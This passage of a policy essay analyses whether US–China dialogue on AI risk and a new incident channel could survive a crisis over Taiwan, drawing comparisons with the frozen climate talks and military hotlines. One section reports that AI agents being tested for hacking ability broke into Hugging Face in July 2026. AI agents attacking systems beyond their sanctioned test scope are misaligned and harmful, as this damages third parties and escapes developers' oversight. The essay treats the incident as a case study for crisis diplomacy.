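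The United States and China kept competing over AI around the time of the November talks. Bessent said on CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models reportedly being used for cyberattacks (聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*). In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without buying the hardware.

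These rules could hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke the understandings between the two presidents, and warned of countermeasures. It then held off on countermeasures, and on 24 November it extended its own pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals that American industry needs.

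If the 27 November round was delayed, the chip rules are a more likely cause than Taiwan. The rules had come out only days before, and China's commerce ministry was handling both the protest and the trade talks that include AI. There had been no new developments on the arms package.

Industrial competition also explains the long gap after the Geneva meeting better than arms sales do. The Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions at that meeting, and for the next year and a half Washington announced no arms package on the scale of the one in December 2025. The change of president also explains part of the gap, because the new administration distrusted international rules on AI and had no reason to hurry back to a dialogue Biden had started.

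Rivalry alone can't explain why the talks resumed. The competition was at least as fierce in September 2026 as in 2024, yet the two governments opened a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel. They may have become more worried about accidents, or the presidents may just have wanted something to announce. Rivalry seems to limit what officials can discuss more than whether they meet. Bessent said the contest for leadership would not affect the understanding on military AI.

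### What continued unofficially

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while their officials did not. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing run the best established of these Track II channels. Its first session, held in Beijing in October 2019, predates all of the official AI talks. Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, led the second in Munich on 14 February 2020 (CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020)).

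The dialogue survived the crisis of 2022 and went on to more detailed work. By September 2023 its members were discussing an eighth round, so they had held at least five since Munich. It is unclear from CISS's numbering whether any of these took place between Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and the Bali summit that November, when contact would have been hardest. At an online meeting on 19 September 2023, the dialogue's terminology group went through 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists, aiming to publish a joint glossary (CISS (2023)).

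The unofficial dialogue held its 13th round in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025. More than 30 people took part, and the speakers included Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Da Wei, the director of CISS. Participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control" (CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). The dialogue had by then held about five rounds since the autumn of 2023, while the two governments had held one.

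A separate AI dialogue met for the third time on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after Trump returned to office. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs organised the Chinese side, and its delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington (Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*). In October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry held the eighth meeting in a series on the digital economy, spending four days in Beijing on topics that included semiconductors (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025).

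It is hard to say how much of this reached the officials, because there is no account for AI like Sarah Beran's for the military channels. Two governments have to agree on what a serious AI incident is before they can warn each other of one. The official channel lacks that agreement, and the experts in Dubai had spent two days on roughly that question ten months before the presidents announced the channel.

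## How far does the climate precedent carry over to AI risk?

Beijing seems to have approached its first official AI talks with Washington much as it had the climate talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese view of those talks as "somewhat similar to past climate dialogues", meaning a technical discussion that was also a "cooperation pillar" of the relationship. Washington saw them more as a specialised channel for managing risk. The climate freeze is therefore a natural precedent, because a government can suspend a dialogue it treats as a pillar to show that the relationship is in trouble. But AI differs from climate in some ways that help the talks and in others that make them more vulnerable.

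### Comparing the two problems

| Feature | Climate talks | AI talks | Are AI talks easier or harder to insulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | A commons, so the whole world shares the benefit of talking | Partly a public good, but a warning mainly helps whoever receives it | Easier |
| Speed of harm | Decades | Possibly minutes | Easier, if both governments believe in the danger |
| Military use | Almost none | Extensive | Harder |
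| Tie to Taiwan | None | The island makes advanced AI chips | Harder |
| Private firms | Governments can count emissions themselves | Firms hold much of the knowledge | Harder |
| Verification | Outsiders can estimate emissions | Outsiders cannot see into a laboratory | Harder for limits, about the same for warnings |
| Who wants the talks | Mostly Washington | Both, for different reasons | Easier |

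Safety from AI disasters is closer to a public good than to a commons in the strict sense. Training a model does not use up a fixed stock that other countries need, but a misused model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, regardless of where it was built, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Climate damage depends on total emissions, while an AI disaster could start with the single least careful developer. Each government therefore has a reason to want to know about the other's laboratories even if its own are safe.

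A warning is most valuable to the country that receives it. In the earlier illustration, China cancelled climate talks that would have prevented $60 million of damage, but it bore only $10 million of that damage itself. If China instead ignored a warning that would have saved its own banks $60 million, it would bear the whole loss, so it has a stronger self-interested reason to keep listening to warnings than it had to continue the climate talks.

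The speed of AI crises should strengthen that reason. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China learning that an AI system built in a third country has begun gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have "only minutes" to respond together. Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador, goes further, saying that AI crises unfold in "milliseconds" while diplomats think in years. Her examples were deepfakes and voice scams, which are well short of catastrophe, and no phone call could help with a crisis that lasts milliseconds. A line between governments is useful for harms that take minutes to days. But the two governments have not yet been through such a crisis with each other, so they may not value the line as highly as Ruhl does.

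AI's military uses make talks about it much harder to protect from tensions over Taiwan than climate talks. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists expected gains from AI in intelligence, targeting and command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Both armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan, so talks on military AI are partly about how they would fight it. That makes them more like the nuclear talks that China put on hold in 2024 than the climate talks. The War on the Rocks article also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026. If that is accurate, both have a strong motive to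 talk, but it comes from the same military use that makes the subject sensitive.

Taiwan's factories make many of the advanced chips that AI models run on. In June 2026 Taipei was considering tighter export controls on AI chips and servers bound for China, in line with American rules, and might make chip smuggling a crime (OECD, *Taiwan Considers Stricter AI Chip Export Controls to China*, 2026). This makes the link between Taiwan and AI substantive in Haas's sense, whereas the link with methane was only tactical. Washington and Beijing can hardly settle who may build the most powerful systems without settling who gets the chips. They can still exchange warnings if both agree to leave chips out of the discussion. That did not happen at Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts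 who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie thinks Washington should keep rejecting any deal that trades "chips for safety".

Private companies build most of the leading models, and officials depend on them for information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has institutions that combine the ability to test models with authority over national security. Either government could promise to warn the other about incidents and then learn of one too late to do so. Even public disclosure is patchy. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. If a channel carries little information, a government also loses little by suspending it.

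Promises about AI are harder to check than promises about emissions. Researchers could estimate China's methane emissions from outside the country even after Beijing stopped publishing figures, but the September 2026 agreement on AI does not provide for verification. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal business secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls in ChinaTalk that the promise was short-lived because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Verification matters less for warnings, since a government can take precautions before it knows whether a warning is true. But during a fight over Taiwan, a false alarm could look like a trick.

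The two governments are closer in how much they want AI talks than they were on climate talks. Washington proposed the system for reporting incidents, but has ruled out going much further. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, as wanting the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". It also quotes a Chinese scholar who called in January for official talks to resume. Beijing also has doubts. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Neither government has shown the open attachment to AI talks that Biden and Kerry showed to climate talks, so Beijing has less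 to gain by using AI talks to punish Washington.

### The argument from the easier case

The climate freeze supports a simple and worrying argument about AI. The climate talks had few military stakes and no material tie to Taiwan, so they should have been as easy to keep out of the dispute as talks on any subject, but Beijing cut them anyway. AI has large military stakes and depends on Taiwan's factories, so Beijing will cut the AI talks too the next time it wants to protest strongly.

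The argument depends on the assumption that Beijing cuts off subjects more readily the closer they are to the dispute, and its choices in 2022 don't fit that assumption very well. It spared trade and signed the audit agreement, although money and technology are much closer to the centre of the rivalry than methane is. China would have lost a lot by cutting off either one. Distance from Taiwan made climate talks easier to keep, but China also lost little by cutting them off. Whether AI talks are more exposed depends on which matters more, how close a subject is to the dispute or how much China would lose by cutting it off.

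The best reply to the pessimists is that both governments may need AI warnings for their own safety. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential even in tense periods. A government that has lost control of an AI system wants the other side to know it was an accident, and one whose banks are under attack wants to know where the attack is coming from. Kerry made a similar argument about climate, that nobody does anyone a favour by cutting emissions, but the self-interest argument for talks is stronger with AI. China could cut its emissions without meeting Americans, but it cannot receive an American warning unless somebody sends it and somebody in Beijing takes it.

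The two militaries have had lines for roughly this purpose for years, and their record is the best available test of the reply.

### The call China declined

Within hours of the US shooting down the Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. Wei declined the call. China's defence ministry said that Washington's "irresponsible and seriously wrong practice" had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talking (Caixin's *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat* (2023)). China had never suspended the line, which was not among its eight countermeasures of August 2022.

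The Associated Press (2023) explains that calls on the US–China military hotline must be arranged in advance. Under a 2008 agreement, one capital requests a joint call or video conference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. On more sensitive matters, they promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen". In March 2009, after Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, a Pentagon adviser recalled that the line "just rang". Officials did not speak until about 24 hours later.

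Attempts at contact have also failed when there was no crisis. In the first months of his term, Austin tried three times to arrange talks with a senior Chinese general and failed each time, according to reports cited by Carnegie Endowment (2021). Chinese media complained that Austin had ignored protocol.

American officials and analysts offer two main explanations for Beijing's silence on hotlines. One is that China's leaders make such decisions slowly and collectively, so a general cannot talk freely to a foreign counterpart. The other is distrust. Rear Admiral Mike Studeman suggested, according to Breaking Defense, that Beijing sees a hotline as a "safety net" that encourages American forces to take risks, and hopes that silence will make them more careful. Both explanations are American guesses about Chinese motives. The first, if right, is the more serious problem for AI, because Beijing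 might take a day to accept a call even if it badly wanted to hear the warning.

The reply is still partly right. Austin wanted to explain something the United States had already done, and listening would not have spared China any damage. The line reportedly worked better in 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. Ruhl recounts that General Mark Milley, the top US officer, allegedly used it to promise his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. China took that call, which carried information it needed for its own safety. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Beijing cannot know what a call is about until it answers. Still, they suggest that China's use of a line depends on what it expects to hear.

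The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments before they set it up, and the United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI.

US–China military contacts were working well in late 2026. At the November meeting on crisis communication in Washington, the two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to reach each other (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). China's defence ministry said it "values strategic communication" with the US military, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Sedney's experience with holiday greetings is a reason not to read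 too much into this. The contacts had also faltered in November 2024, only a year after the Woodside summit restored them, when China's defence minister declined to meet Austin (Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024)).

### Applying the suspension rule to an incident channel

Under the suspension rule, g × A > L, China closes a channel after a grievance as serious as Pelosi's visit (g = 1) if Washington's attachment to the channel (A) is greater than China's loss from closing it (L). The table applies this rule to the incident channel at three possible stages, with illustrative scores on the same scale as before.

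| Stage of the incident channel | A | L | Closes when g is above | Result of another visit like Pelosi's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has never carried a real warning | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | Closed |
| It has given China one valuable warning | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | Open |
| It has done so, and Washington now publicly depends on it | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | Closed |

The first row describes the channel as it stood in late 2026, as far as anyone outside the two governments can tell. Its threshold is almost the same as the climate talks' 0.38, so on these scores a new incident channel is about as fragile as they were. One good warning would make it considerably less fragile, but the channel has to survive until an incident occurs, and it is weakest before it has proved useful. The third row is awkward for the channel's supporters, because the more Washington praises and relies on the channel, the better a target it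 becomes.

The scores could be wrong in either direction. The AI talks now take place within the trade consultations, so Beijing might worry that ending the AI talks would disturb the tariff talks, which would give it more to lose. But it could also drop AI from the agenda and keep talking about tariffs.

The rule covers decisions to suspend a channel, but the balloon episode showed that China can also leave a channel formally open and refuse a single call. Refusing a call has few consequences for China, since nobody has to announce anything and the line is available again the next day. An incident channel could therefore pass the test in the table and still fail when it was needed.

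### What three, eleven or fifteen months of silence would mean

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had taken part.

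Suppose the two governments had already had an AI dialogue, and China had suspended it on the first day of the attack. A pause of 3.4 months, as long as the formal suspension of the climate talks, would have lasted until late October and covered the attack, the disclosure, METR's investigation and the September summit where the presidents agreed on the incident channel. A pause of 11 months, roughly the gap before Kerry's trip to Beijing, would have lasted until June 2027, and one of 15.3 months, the time it took to restore the military meetings, until October 2027.

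The longer gaps would leave earlier work on AI risk out of date, which did not happen in the climate talks. Kerry and Xie could return to most of their 2021 agenda in 2023 because methane had not changed. Ruhl warns that safeguards aimed at today's AI capabilities stay relevant for no more than a few months. After 11 or 15 months, officials would probably have to redefine what counts as a serious incident.

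As a rough estimate, if there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the line would carry a warning worth $10 billion to China, a silence of 3.4 months costs China about $280 million on average, 11 months about $920 million and 15.3 months about $1.3 billion. The actual loss would be either nothing or $10 billion. The estimate also assumes that incidents are equally likely to matter at any time. But a freeze over Taiwan would begin in a crisis, when each side is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack, so its first weeks would probably be its most dangerous. The climate freeze carried no such danger in its first weeks.

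When the July attack happened, officials had held no round of AI talks since Geneva, almost 26 months before. There is no sign that this gap hurt China. The main reason is that Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly within days. According to Thorbecke, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if it hadn't. Public disclosure can largely replace an official warning when the victim is willing to speak.

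A call between Washington and Beijing would have been much less useful if the agents had broken into a Chinese company that kept quiet. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the break-in ended. During that week, Beijing could have traced the intrusion to an American company without being able to rule out an American government operation. Washington could not have explained much either, because it depended on OpenAI to find out what had happened. On a call, it could still have said that it had ordered no attack and was looking into it. That would have helped modestly in a calm July, but it could matter a great deal while Chinese missiles are landing around Taiwan.

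### What Kimmel's experts thought feasible

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial (Track II) talks on AI safety. He asked each of them to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

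Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

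- the risk that AI models help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The average scores aren't very precise because only thirteen people took part. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average for that topic would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel recruited all seven from his professional contacts and found the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. None of the seven was a Chinese official, though Chinese officials' views of feasibility matter at least as much. Kimmel also doesn't explain how he converted a five-point scale into a percentage.

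The gap between the groups is still informative because it fits their experience. The former officials had watched talks collapse, while the Track II participants had chosen to take part in talks that continued. The officials' experience is more relevant to a dialogue between governments.

The survey provides less evidence about whether talks can be insulated from tensions over Taiwan, because its participants rated the chance of progress on each topic and did not say which talks would survive a crisis. Talks on a topic rated as feasible can still be halted over Taiwan. The former officials considered nuclear risk one of the two most feasible topics, probably because of the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima, but China had put its official nuclear talks on hold four months before Lima and named Taiwan as the reason.

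### Did AI cooperation survive where climate cooperation failed?

Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, makes a more hopeful comparison in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest. He argues that cooperation on AI research "survived a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels could not". His evidence includes the privately funded Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its joint glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. He also cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have met five times since October 2023 and where leading scientists from both countries have agreed on "red lines", such as one against AI systems copying themselves without permission.

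Yaqi Li gives three reasons for this resilience. First, the technical risks threaten both countries. Second, no established scientific body assesses AI risk for governments the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, so researchers are filling that gap. Third, the people involved know each other well, often from the same few institutes.

The cooperation he describes is real, but he compares research and unofficial meetings on AI with official diplomacy on climate. Official talks recovered faster on climate, where they resumed in less than four months, than on AI, where they lapsed for more than two years after Geneva. Unofficial climate work also continued. The evidence mostly shows that unofficial contacts survive tensions better than official ones, whatever the subject.

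His reasons have a similar weakness. Climate risk threatens both countries at least as clearly as AI risk does, and Kerry and Xie knew each other very well. Only the lack of a scientific panel is specific to AI, and that may better explain why researchers are so busy than why governments leave them alone.

Taiwan also plays almost no part in the comparison. Yaqi Li says the climate channel shrank because it depended on sponsorship by top leaders, which Trump withdrew in his first term. He mentions the crisis over Taiwan only as one of several that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue outlasted. His explanation is a good one, and it implies that the official AI dialogue should be fragile, because that dialogue depends on two presidents at least as heavily as the climate talks did.

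He admits that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and says that no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into American technical standards. There may be one exception. According to Brookings, the participants in the unofficial dialogue had agreed by April 2024 that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and had worked discreetly, partly to prepare the way for official talks. Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle seven months later. Brookings's account doesn't prove that one agreement led to the other, but the unofficial talks were meant to produce this sort of result.

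### Insulating the talks without relying on them

The two governments would give up little by trying to insulate the AI talks. War on the Rocks notes that the dialogue and the incident channel do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. Even R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, supports talking and setting up channels for managing crises. If the attempt fails, the two governments will be roughly where they were in July 2026.

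A narrow agenda would be the easiest to protect. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest, with no tariff truce or chip sale offered in return for safety promises. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels that already handle them. The misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals has the widest support as a first topic. Kimmel's experts rated it highly, an article from Tsinghua CISS calls it perhaps the most promising area, and Bessent has described keeping powerful models from non-state actors as the aim of the talks. It also has about as little to do with Taiwan as any AI topic can. A larger agenda, such as the one in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), might reduce the danger more if it succeeded. But agreement on how fast to develop AI would bring chips, military advantage and verification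 back into the talks.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body through which the two countries would define AI incidents, routinely share information, set procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the talks on military safety at sea, and conclude that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. Those talks are a less encouraging model than Godek and Elmgren suggest. China cancelled them over Pelosi's visit and did not hold another round until April 2024, 20 months later. The talks have since continued through a record arms sale, so regular meetings may help a channel to recover and to withstand moderate disputes, but they did not protect it from a severe one.

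That is the main reason not to rely on the AI channel. Voluntary measures of this kind are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. The two governments may also mean different things by the same words. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats as much as protecting users from harm.

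Relying on the other side's warnings could itself be dangerous. If American officials expected Beijing to warn them of a runaway AI system, they might spend less on detecting one themselves, and would discover only in an emergency that no warning was coming. Studeman thought Beijing suspected Washington of treating hotlines as a safety net, and for AI that would be a fair criticism of either government. Each needs defences that work when the other side doesn't answer, including its own monitoring and rules that make companies report incidents quickly. Those defences would also give each government accurate information to share when it does call.
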